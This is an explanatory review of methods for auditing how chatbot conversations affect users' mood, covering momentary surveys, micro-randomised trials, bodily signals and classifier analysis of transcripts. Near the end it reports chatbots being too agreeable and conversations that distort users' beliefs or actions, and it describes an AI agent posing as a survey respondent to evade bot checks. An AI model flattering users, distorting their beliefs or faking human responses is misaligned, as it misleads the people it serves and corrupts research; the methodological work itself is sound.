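Studies so far have used daily surveys or ratings tied to the chat to measure how chatbot conversations affect users. No study published in 2026 seems to have prompted users at random times of day for this purpose. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for momentary assessment of young people's chatbot use, frequent enough to follow changes within a person.

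Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and sent both groups eleven daily surveys. The 14-day group reported interacting with more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened over time. Their loneliness, measured with longer questionnaires, fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, but their emotional state didn't change significantly. The UBC trial, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, also used daily surveys.

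*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in 2026, reports the best-known week-long study of momentary ratings. One group of 314 people completed seven daily 15-minute chats with a friendly companion built on GPT-4, and answered three questions about their loneliness before and after each chat. The control group of 362 people only answered the same questions, once a day.

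Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 on a 100-point scale before the chats and 30.7 after them, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. Ratings after the chats were also about 5 points below the control group's, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. People chatted because the study told them to, not because they felt lonely at that moment, so most of the fall is probably due to the session rather than its timing.

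The relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week, though. Based on the published coefficients, the control group's average loneliness was about 36, so people with a companion were about as lonely before each chat as people who never chatted. Loneliness declined gradually over the week in both groups. In the working paper's abstract, De Freitas and colleagues wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they claim only "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

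The control group also leaves open whether another activity would have worked, since its daily task took 1.4 minutes and the chatbot group's took 19.8. A one-session experiment in the same working paper tested some alternatives. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after 15 minutes with a chatbot and by 7.1 after 15 minutes with another participant. It fell by 3.1 points after watching YouTube videos, but that could be due to chance. Doing nothing for 15 minutes raised loneliness by 4.9 points. A company could therefore nearly double its chatbot's apparent benefit by comparing it with doing nothing.

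### When people chat because they feel low

In daily life, people choose when to use a chatbot. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that evenings of heavy television viewing tended to follow afternoons when people had felt worse than usual, and people probably turn to chatbots in much the same way. This can seriously mislead researchers, because a low mood often lifts on its own, and a chatbot that had no effect would then appear to have helped.

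Take a user whose mood is usually 60 and who opens the chatbot when it has dropped to 40. Suppose that her ratings an hour apart have a correlation of 0.5. An hour later, her expected mood is her usual mood plus half of the remaining gap:

60 + 0.5 × (40 − 60) = 50.

Her mood has risen by 10 points, from 40 to 50, without any effect from the chatbot. This is regression to the mean. It also made the saddest users seem to improve in the previous section, but here it occurs within one person, because she chose a low moment to start the chat. If she rated her mood at 47 afterward, the company would report a gain of 7 points, even though the chatbot had left her mood 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

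Experience sampling doesn't solve this by itself. A multilevel model compares her ratings after chats with her ratings at other times, when her mood is about 60, so the same harmless chatbot now appears to lower her mood by 10 points.

| Comparison for her mood an hour after a chat | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Her mood just before the chat | 50 − 40 | +10 |
| Her usual mood | 50 − 60 | −10 |
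| Hours that began equally low, without a chat | 50 − 50 | 0 |

The last comparison gives the right answer in this example, and a researcher can approximate it by adding the mood rating from just before the chat to the model. This works only if two hours that both start at 40 are otherwise alike, and they may not be. A woman who opens a chatbot at 40 because her sister has hung up on her may have a worse hour ahead than a woman who is at 40 because she skipped lunch, yet their ratings are the same. Random error in the rating also leaves some regression to the mean uncorrected.

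In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 users of role-play companions chatted on a research platform for seven days. They rated their mood with emojis at their first login of the day, after five minutes of chat and after another five. Mood rose across the three ratings. Deng and colleagues describe the design as ecological momentary assessment and the rise as emotional relief. Some of the rise may be relief, but the design can't separate it from recovery that would have happened anyway, because users chose when to log in, nobody rated their mood away from the chat, and there was no group without a companion.

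Deng and colleagues' more alarming result is that depression symptoms rebounded among mildly distressed users in the week after they stopped chatting. This result is based on ten people, and its test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.04 they report.

### Tossing a coin at every conversation

The remedy is to randomise at the moment when the user has already decided to chat. In a micro-randomised trial, a computer randomly assigns each person a treatment many times instead of once at the start. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the software gave psychotherapy students one of four review activities, each with a probability of 25%, after every practice session with an AI-simulated patient. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants answered a daily survey and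 then received a motivational message from one of five systems, some of them language models. A new random draw chose the system each day, so the study compared AI systems within the same person.

For an audit, the computer would toss a coin whenever a user opened a new conversation, and connect her to either the old version or the new one. A separate app would ask about her mood an hour later, whether she was still chatting or not. In the notation of the first section, the target is

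effect = average of Yᵢₜ(new) − Yᵢₜ(old)

over all users i and all the moments t at which they opened the chatbot. Statisticians call this a causal excursion effect, because each toss sends the user on a short excursion from whatever she had been doing. The low moods that drive people to chat are equally common on both sides of the coin. With two useless versions, users would start at 40 and drift up to 50 in either case, and the difference would be zero. If the new version's users reached only 47, the missing 3 points would be its doing.

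This design needs far fewer people than the one in the previous section. If 100 users each start 20 conversations, the auditor has 2,000 coin tosses and a margin of error of about 1.75 points, provided that the effect is similar from user to user. With one toss per person, the same margin required 2,000 people.

Comparing the chatbot with no chatbot is more difficult. An auditor can randomise access, so that the app sometimes opens only after an hour's delay, but locking out someone in distress is hard to defend. The auditor can instead randomise invitations to chat, which people can ignore. The analysis must then compare invited with uninvited moments, whether or not the user chatted, and this makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. If an invitation raises the chance of a chat from 20% to 60%, a true effect of 5 points will be measured as 2.

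Micro-randomised trials suit effects that fade quickly. If Monday's conversation still affects a user's mood on Tuesday, or the chatbot remembers it, the results for Tuesday's version will include some of the effect of Monday's. Users may also notice that the chatbot's personality has changed overnight and be annoyed by the switching rather than by either version. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops ways to estimate longer-term effects from such trials, but giving each user a single version for a month is a simpler way to measure that version's effect over the month.

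### Missed prompts

Participants miss some prompts. The adolescents in Beyens and colleagues' study completed 83% of theirs on average. In Pouwels and colleagues' longer study, the average fell from 77% in the first three weeks to 58% in the next three, even with payment for each answer and daily prizes. Wrzus and Neubauer's 2023 meta-analysis of several hundred studies found average compliance of 79%. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) notes that the studies behind such averages differ widely in design, samples, incentives and reporting, and that the meta-analyses don't show that a shorter questionnaire always raises compliance.

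Which prompts people miss matters more than how many they miss. Suppose users of two versions of a chatbot feel good (65) half the time and low (45) the other half, so their true average is 55. With the old version, they answer 90% of prompts when they feel good and 50% when they feel low, which gives a recorded average of 57.9. The new version makes users more reluctant to be disturbed when they feel low, so they answer only 30% of prompts at those moments and still 90% when they feel good. The recorded average rises to 60, and the new version appears to have improved mood by about 2 points.

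Dropout has similar effects, and which group loses more people depends on the study's tasks and pay. De Freitas and colleagues lost 23% of the people who had to chat every day and 14% of the controls. Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, who could earn an $80 bonus for doing so, and 26% of the controls, who could earn $5.71. Comparing two versions of a chatbot avoids most of this problem, because both groups can have the same task and pay. The auditor should still report response rates separately for each version, and check whether users who rated their mood low at one prompt were more likely to miss the next.

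### Answers that the study changes

People tend to report more distress when they first answer a questionnaire than they do later, even if nothing in their lives has improved. Shrout and colleagues named this the initial elevation bias in 2018. It may explain part of the decline in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found in their control group, which received no help with loneliness, although they suggest that the daily check-ins felt caring. A company that tracked new users through their first week without a comparison group would see the same decline and could easily credit its chatbot. An auditor can discard the first day or two of ratings but still needs a comparison group on the same schedule.

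Asking people about their mood can also change it, an effect researchers call reactivity. De Freitas and colleagues worried that asking about loneliness before a chat might produce the drop afterwards, so they ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only once, at the end. People who had talked to the companion were still 11 points less lonely than people who had talked to a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Asking beforehand is therefore unlikely to have created the whole effect.

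Reactivity gets worse when a chatbot asks the questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a bot prompt 39 people at five random times a day for a week. It acknowledged each rating neutrally for half of them and replied to the others with sympathy or delight, and emojis. The group that got emotional replies placed 81% of their ratings on the pleasant side of the scale, compared with 69% for the neutral group, but a questionnaire about the whole week showed no significant difference in how much their positive affect had changed. Perhaps the kind replies cheered people up briefly, or perhaps people like to give good news to a bot that says it is proud of them. One participant wrote that the notifications "amplified how I was feeling", and another felt committed to the emotional profile that the ratings had created. A mood app used in an audit should therefore thank every participant in the same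 words.

### Answers that no person wrote

Experience sampling studies pay participants small sums for many short answers, and people now hand this kind of work to AI agents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that filled in online surveys as an invented person, and it passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. An agent can also answer a mood prompt within a minute, report a plausible dip on Monday morning and skip occasional prompts to make its responses look realistic.

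If the agents' answers don't depend on which version of the chatbot the participant received, they shrink the measured difference between versions. With one fake participant in five, a true difference of 2.5 points appears as 2. Larger samples don't correct this, and because heavy users of AI are probably the most likely to delegate their answers, fake answers may replace those of the people the audit is about. Checks on the text of answers are of little use when participants answer with a slider. It is safer to recruit people whose identity and chatbot the auditor can confirm, to collect ratings in a phone app rather than on a web page, and to pay for taking part in the study rather than for each completed prompt, so that participants don't lose money when they miss one.

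## Heart rate, skin conductance and other bodily measures

An AI agent can answer a mood prompt on a participant's behalf, but it has no heart rate or other bodily signals to record. Researchers can also record these signals continuously, so they can follow a user through a conversation without interrupting it. Most of the signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch generally prepares the body to use energy, and its parasympathetic branch helps the body recover. Energy use is fairly directly related to arousal but much more loosely to valence, since people use energy both when dancing and when quarrelling.

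### Skin conductance

To measure skin conductance, a researcher attaches two electrodes to the fingers or palm and applies a voltage too small to feel. Sweat conducts electricity, so more current flows as the sweat glands fill. The conductance level, measured in microsiemens, drifts slowly over minutes. Brief peaks above this level, called skin conductance responses, start a second or more after something startles or interests the person.

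Researchers can count the peaks in skin conductance or average their heights, and the average depends on whether they include replies that produced no peak. Suppose a user reads ten replies and five of them each produce a peak of 0.4 microsiemens. The amplitude, which is the average over the peaks alone, is 0.4. The magnitude, which is the average over all ten replies with the other five counted as zero, is 0.2. If a new version of the chatbot produced the same peak after every reply, the magnitude would double and the amplitude would stay the same. An auditor should therefore choose the score before looking at the data.

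Skin conductance changes with arousal but gives almost no information about valence. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced an emotion and compared bodily signals with a baseline. Skin conductance responses increased by 0.50 standard deviations when people were happy and by 0.45 when they were sad.

Media researchers have used skin conductance since the 1960s. In a study published in 1964, Richard Lazarus and his colleagues showed people a film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. Viewers' skin conductance rose less when the narrator denied the pain or described the rite with scientific detachment than when the narrator dwelt on the suffering. An auditor could run a similar test by giving two versions of a chatbot the same bad news to discuss.

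### Heart rate and its variability

Electrodes on the chest pick up the electrical signal of each heartbeat, and software measures the time between beats. Watches and rings shine light into the skin to detect the pulse of blood, which is more convenient but more sensitive to movement. If four intervals between beats are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the average is 820. Dividing the 60,000 milliseconds in a minute by 820 gives a heart rate of about 73 beats per minute.

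Heart rate variability is how much these intervals differ. A common score takes the difference between each interval and the next (here 50, −60 and 50), squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root:

√((2,500 + 3,600 + 2,500)/3) = 54 milliseconds.

The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so heart rate variability depends on breathing as well as on parasympathetic activity.

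*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists heart rate among the measures that vary with valence. People's hearts do tend to slow more when they look at unpleasant pictures than at pleasant ones, but the pattern doesn't hold in general. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, heart rate rose by about the same amount in happiness (0.33 standard deviations) as in sadness (0.36).

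| Average change from baseline, in standard deviations | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Heart rate variability | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Skin conductance level | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.13 |

None of the changes in heart rate variability was statistically significant, although the estimates come from at most nine samples per emotion. On this evidence, heart rate variability does not track valence or arousal well enough for an audit to rely on it.

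Heart rate also depends on attention. The media researcher Annie Lang found in 1990 that viewers' hearts briefly slowed after cuts and other sudden changes in television commercials. A chatbot's reply appearing on the screen may slow the user's heart in the same way, whether or not it changes their mood.

### Facial muscles

Facial electromyography, or EMG, records the electrical activity of facial muscles through small electrodes on the skin. One pair sits over the corrugator, which draws the eyebrows together, and another over the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth. The electrodes can detect activity too weak to see. Software filters out interference, turns negative voltages positive so that they don't cancel the positive ones, and averages the result over short periods. The score is usually the change from the few seconds before the event being studied.

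Corrugator activity comes closest to a measure of valence of the signals here. In a 2003 study, Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo showed people pictures, played them sounds and gave them words to read. Corrugator activity fell steadily as the material became more pleasant. Zygomaticus activity followed valence less closely. It increased with very pleasant material but differed little between mildly unpleasant and neutral material.

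People also smile for social reasons. In 1991 Alan Fridlund reported that people watching a pleasant video smiled more if they believed a friend was watching it in another room, but didn't report feeling happier. Users may well smile at a chatbot's joke out of the same habit. In 2006 Niklas Ravaja and colleagues recorded 36 young adults playing a video game and found that even some of the players' own failures produced facial activity typical of positive emotion. Similarly, a user who grins at a chatbot's absurd answer isn't necessarily pleased with it.

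### Pupil size

An eye tracker films the eye in infrared light, and software measures the pupil's diameter, fills in the gaps left by blinks and subtracts the diameter recorded just before the event. Pupils widen for both pleasant and unpleasant material, so *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* groups pupil dilation with skin conductance as a measure of arousal.

Light is the main problem with using pupil size to measure mood, because it can change the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, while emotional pictures usually change it by a fraction of one. Mental effort also has an effect. Kahneman and Beatty found in 1966 that people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory. If a new version of a chatbot had a darker background or gave answers that were harder to follow, users' pupils would widen even if their mood hadn't changed.

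### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

Some companies hope to identify particular emotions, such as anger or sadness, from combinations of signals. This would work if each emotion had its own bodily pattern, or "fingerprint". Siegel and colleagues contrast this idea with a "population" view, in which anger is a collection of varied episodes. An angry person may shout, freeze or smile, and each action makes different demands on the heart and lungs.

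Their results favour the population view. Anger and fear raised heart rate by almost the same amount, as did happiness and sadness. Studies of the same emotion often disagreed by more than chance would explain. The largest average effect was a rise in breathing rate of 1.47 standard deviations in anger, but breathing rate also rose by 0.91 standard deviations in fear.

Siegel and colleagues also trained a pattern classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from examples, to identify the emotion from all the signals together. It had to choose among five emotions and a neutral state, and got 76 of 241 cases (31.5%) right. Random guessing would get about 17% right, but a program that always answered "anger" would have got 75 cases right.

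This was a hard test, though. Each case was a group average from a published study, and more than half of the values were missing, so the researchers had to estimate them from the rest. A classifier might do better with complete recordings from individual people.

Other researchers think the patterns exist. In *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* (1992), Robert Levenson argued that the evidence supported a limited set of differences between emotions, some of which other laboratories had also found. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that autonomic responses were, to a considerable degree, specific to particular emotions. Levenson has also argued that emotions induced in the laboratory may be too weak to produce a full pattern, which is plausible, since few people get as angry at a film clip as they do at events in their own lives.

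The best evidence that emotions differ in their autonomic patterns comes from later work with pattern classification. Stephens, Christie and Friedman in 2010, and Kragel and LaBar in 2013, each distinguished emotions from combinations of autonomic signals with better than chance accuracy. More recently, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found recurring bodily states that were more common in trials for some emotions than for others. However, all participants in that study saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or the passage of time could have contributed to the differences.

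The dispute is about what a successful classifier proves. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that experimenters typically choose material that separates the emotions as clearly as possible. A classifier trained on such material may learn patterns specific to those clips. According to Siegel and colleagues, the patterns from the 2010 and 2013 experiments didn't match, even though both experiments used the same films and music. A pattern that changes between two such similar experiments is unlikely to hold for new people in ordinary conversations, as an auditor would need it to.

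The same problem affects software that labels faces. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people can't reliably infer an emotion from facial movements alone. In interviews about the review, Barrett estimated that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating. According to Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis tells us little about emotion*, she and her co-authors say that software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study in which actors used a wide variety of faces to portray the same emotion.

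Critics of the review, whose commentary appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, respond that most scientists consider expressions meaningful but don't expect them to match six basic emotions one-to-one. They want researchers to study the face together with the voice, head and body. That may eventually work better, but it doesn't support using a program that labels a frown "anger". The claim that corrugator activity is a rough measure of valence is more modest, and it doesn't require a distinct facial expression for each emotion.

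### Stress scores from watches and rings

Many watches and rings turn heart rate and its variability into a "stress score", often using a formula the manufacturer keeps secret. In 2025 Siepe, Fried and colleagues compared the scores from Garmin watches with the stress ratings that 781 students in the Netherlands gave four times a day for about three months. For most students, the watch's score had practically no relationship with how stressed they said they were. The watch's record of how long they slept agreed better with their ratings of their sleep.

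The watches may still have measured the heart accurately. An hour of lively conversation can raise bodily arousal without any stress, and a user can worry while her heart beats slowly. Campbell and Ehlert found in 2012 that bodily and reported responses corresponded weakly even in the laboratory, where researchers stress people with public speaking and mental arithmetic.

Neupane, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management*, give an idea of what sets off such a device. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students who study stress, wore smartwatches for 22 days and described what was happening when an app detected signs of stress. They logged 98 events, of which 43 were negative, 30 neutral and 25 positive (celebrating an achievement, for example). On 22 occasions they wanted advice from a chatbot. The 98 events exclude any alarms they answered with "No",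 so fewer than 44% of alarms may have coincided with a bad moment. The two are not typical users, but their experience fits what the laboratory studies imply about arousal.

### What an alarm means

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if distress is rare. Suppose that a user is distressed in 5% of moments. A detector notices 80% of these moments (its sensitivity), and also sounds in 20% of the others. In 1,000 moments, this gives:

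| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%, coincide with distress. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only 10 of the 770 moments without one involve distress, but 95% of all moments were already free of distress.

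An auditor who compares two versions of a chatbot doesn't need every alarm to be right. If p is the share of moments when users are distressed, then

alarm rate = 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p).

If a new version doubled distress from 5% to 10% of moments, alarms would rise from 23% to 26%, and a large trial could detect the difference. But the comparison works only if the false-alarm rate is the same for both versions. If the new version left distress at 5% but got users to type more, and the extra typing raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 23%, alarms would also rise to 26%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the new version had doubled its users' distress.

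### Typing, talking and sitting still

Chatbot users type or talk, which can change physiological signals, whereas participants in most emotion experiments sit quietly and look at something. Typing moves the fingers that carry the skin conductance electrodes. Speech changes breathing, which affects heart rate variability, and it moves the zygomaticus even when the speaker isn't smiling. Reading a difficult answer can make a user frown in concentration.

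Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025) tried to detect emotion from bodily signals during spoken conversation in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*. They recorded skin conductance, pulse and brain activity while 23 people talked with a "digital human", an animated woman on a screen. Every five seconds, software took the last 20 seconds of each signal and classified the person's arousal and valence as high or low. They used 20 seconds because their software needed at least that much to calculate heart rate variability, but a user's feelings can change more than once in that time.

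The digital human then mirrored the detected emotion, for example with a sad face for low arousal and low valence. Participants felt stronger emotions and were more engaged than with a neutral version that didn't detect emotion. This doesn't show that the detection was accurate, because a face that changed at plausible moments might have had the same effect. The researchers list recognition accuracy as a remaining problem. A fairer comparison would use a face controlled by another participant's recording.

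*MEM-STRESS*, the field study of a stress-management chatbot, shows how easily a lower heart rate from sitting still can be mistaken for a sign of calm. It followed 60 adults for four weeks. The researchers didn't assign them to groups at random; participants answered one of two flyers, one of which invited them to try a smart ring. In the 30 participants whose chatbot used data from the ring, heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during chats, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after.

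The dip in heart rate during the chats may have come from sitting still rather than from the chatbot. Someone who walks home, sits at a desk for 15 minutes and then cooks dinner will probably show the same dip whether they spend that time chatting or doing a crossword. Daily heart rate in the study averaged between 86 and 91 beats per minute, so participants were probably less active even in the hours around the chats than during the rest of the day. Just before each chat, they also recalled and wrote about a stressful event, which may have raised their heart rate.

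The three averages cover different sets of sessions. The "during" figure comes from 107 sessions and the other two from 290 each, because the ring normally took a reading only about every five minutes and many chats had none. This alone could produce a dip. For example, if half of the participants always had a heart rate of 72 beats per minute and the other half always had 88, the average across equal numbers of sessions from each half would be 80. If 73% of the readings during chats came from the half with the lower heart rate, the average during chats would be about 76, although nobody's heart rate had changed. The researchers sensibly don't attribute the dip to the chatbot.

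The ring's other data are inconclusive. It measured heart rate variability only during sleep, so it couldn't show changes during a chat. It also recorded more minutes of high stress per day after the first sessions, although the same participants' scores on a stress questionnaire fell by 14%. The ring was still being calibrated to each person's usual values in the first weeks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

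A chatbot can also change bodily signals without changing mood. The ring-informed chatbot mentioned mindful breathing in 22% of its sessions. Slow breathing usually increases heart rate variability while it lasts, so a version that recommended it more often could appear to relax users who were only following its breathing instructions.

An auditor can partly correct for the effects of typing or speaking by choosing a better baseline. Suppose a user's heart rate is 70 beats per minute at rest, 75 while she types a neutral text and 77 while she chats. The chat raised her heart rate by 7 beats compared with rest, but by only 2 compared with typing. The neutral task should involve about as much typing or speech as the chat, and a motion sensor can identify minutes when the user got up. *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions* offers public recordings of up to eight bodily signals,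 with 1,157 cases from seven experiments. In one experiment people wrote messages, which is closer to chatting than looking at pictures is, so its data could help an auditor test her software.

Random assignment can't remove differences that a chatbot version causes. If one version writes long replies and the other asks many questions, users of the second will type more, which will affect their physiological signals regardless of sample size.

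### What bodily data could add

The clearest benefit of bodily measures is that they can track changes during a conversation. Skin conductance might show that a user became agitated in the fourth minute and had calmed down by the tenth, which ratings taken before and after the conversation can't. It is still hard to tell what caused a peak, because a user may take 20 seconds to read a reply and any sentence in it could be responsible. A film cut, by comparison, happens at a known instant. In the laboratory, the auditor could display replies one sentence at a time, but this would make the conversation less natural.

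Bodily signals can also help decide when to ask for a rating. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, researchers prompted people when their heart activity changed substantially while they weren't moving. Participants then described how they felt, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the signal. The same bodily pattern came with different feelings in different people. An audit could add such prompts to random ones, but would need to analyse the two separately, because a chatbot version that changed users' heart rate more often would also trigger more ratings.

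Sensors may also reveal arousal that users are too polite to report, although knowing that someone is measuring their pulse may itself make participants tense. Covert sensing would avoid this but would intrude on their privacy.

Small samples limit what these measures can detect. The 202 studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled had 8,443 participants, or about 42 each. An auditor who divided 42 people equally between two versions of a chatbot would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a routine update is unlikely to have such a large effect. Having each person try both versions in random order would improve precision by removing stable differences between people, such as resting heart rate, but electrodes would still restrict the study to short laboratory sessions. Wearables allow larger samples and longer periods, but their signals are less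 precise.

Ratings are still necessary to measure valence. If users of a new version report feeling worse and their skin conductance rises, the rise suggests that they are agitated as well as unhappy. The auditor has no good reason to dismiss their reports if the bodily signals don't change, since people can be miserable without any change in pulse or sweating.

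## Reading mood from the conversation itself

Researchers can collect mood ratings and electrode readings only from users who have agreed to take part, but a company that runs a chatbot already has every message its users have typed. If software could infer mood from those messages, an auditor could study millions of people without questioning them, and could include conversations that took place before anyone planned an audit.

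### How software labels emotion

The older method is to count words. Psychologists often use a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which has lists of positive words, such as "love" and "nice", and negative ones, such as "hurt" and "nasty". It calculates what percentage of a text's words are on each list. The basic count ignores context, so "I'm not happy about this" comes out as 20% positive.

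The newer method is to give a language model a message and ask, for example, whether the writer sounds lonely. Language models can usually handle negation, such as "not happy". *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that several popular models rated emotional words and pictures much as people do, though they matched people less well on arousal than on happiness. But that test covered what a word or picture usually evokes, while an auditor needs to know how a particular writer felt, which may not be clear from the message.

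The measured mood can depend on which model labels the text. *CLiVR* (2025), which describes a virtual-reality system for practising conversations with AI patients, compared seven models on the same 427 user utterances. The models labelled 82% to 93% of the utterances neutral and 5% to 17% positive. An auditor who changed labelling models between two versions of a chatbot could easily mistake the effect of the switch for a change in users' mood.

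A model can also label the same conversation differently on different runs. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), three models repeatedly scored call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the customer's state and behaviour, and only 31 met the researchers' criteria for reliability. Newer models may be more consistent, and averaging scores across runs helps. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four runs has a reliability of 4 × 0.5/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8. But averaging reduces only random error, so it won't correct a model that mistakes every terse message for annoyance.

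### What OpenAI counted

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the largest published study of emotional use of ChatGPT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier is a question for a language model, such as whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name like "honey", and the model answers yes, no or unsure.

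Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and self-esteem issues. If a broad classifier finds any, the software runs the related narrower classifiers. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, six the chatbot's, and two an exchange between them. This saves computing time, but if the broad classifiers miss a sign, the related narrower ones don't run.

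OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the study covered nearly 40 million interactions. Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications, or roughly 12 per conversation.

They studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, but even among them, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Of about 6,000 who mostly used English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

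This concentration makes harm hard to detect in an average. Suppose a new version lowers the mood of the most emotionally engaged 1% of users by half a standard deviation and affects no one else. The average falls by 0.005 standard deviations, and an auditor would need more than 600,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

OpenAI also showed users a pop-up survey of 11 questions and received 4,076 responses. Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with classifier results for only about 400 people. Among them, users who considered ChatGPT a friend were more often flagged for expressing affection or seeking support, so the classifiers seem to detect something real. But the survey was mainly about people's relationship with ChatGPT and didn't measure their mood at the time of a conversation, so it can't show that the classifiers measure mood.

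Transcripts can also mislead about causes. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the MIT-OpenAI trial assigned people to voice or text at random, there was no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. The gap in the earlier sample probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice.

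Longer conversations were also more likely to be flagged by mistake when the software classified messages one at a time, because a single positive result flagged the whole conversation. If the software wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, so a version of the chatbot that only kept people talking longer would appear to make them more emotional. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in a separate analysis, and for the main platform data they had the software classify each conversation as a whole.

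In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of rarer and more serious problems. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the company estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, and put the share expressing suicidal intent at 0.15% as well. Here too, most of the flagged users could be false positives. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would make up about two-thirds of a 0.15% estimate.

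### Sentiment from start to finish

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for changes in emotion during a conversation. Researchers classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as affective, meaning that people wanted things like personal advice, counselling or company. For conversations with at least six user messages, a small Claude model then rated the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

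On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring but acknowledged that it had measured users' language, not their emotional states.

The reassurance is limited, because sentiment can rise when mood doesn't. A user might spend three messages describing a row with her brother (scored −0.5) and three asking how to word an apology (scored 0). Her score would rise by half a point even if she felt as bad as before. Anthropic mentions this possibility. The analysis also had no comparison group, and it left out people who quit after four messages, including any the chatbot had upset.

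Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) contains the instructions for the sentiment model, which are to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. They include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This measures tone consistently, but an auditor looking for harm would want to find that message rather than count it as an improvement. In tests, the model correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, and 67.6% of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. None of the tests compared its labels with how the writers felt.

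Anthropic later examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 and of severe attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than usual. But approval fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on plans Claude had made for them, so people's opinion of a conversation can evidently change once they experience its consequences.

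Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. The new definition included questions about health, careers and money, so this figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled since 2025. Anthropic's researchers measured how often Claude was too agreeable, but noted that transcripts couldn't show whether it had changed anyone's mind.

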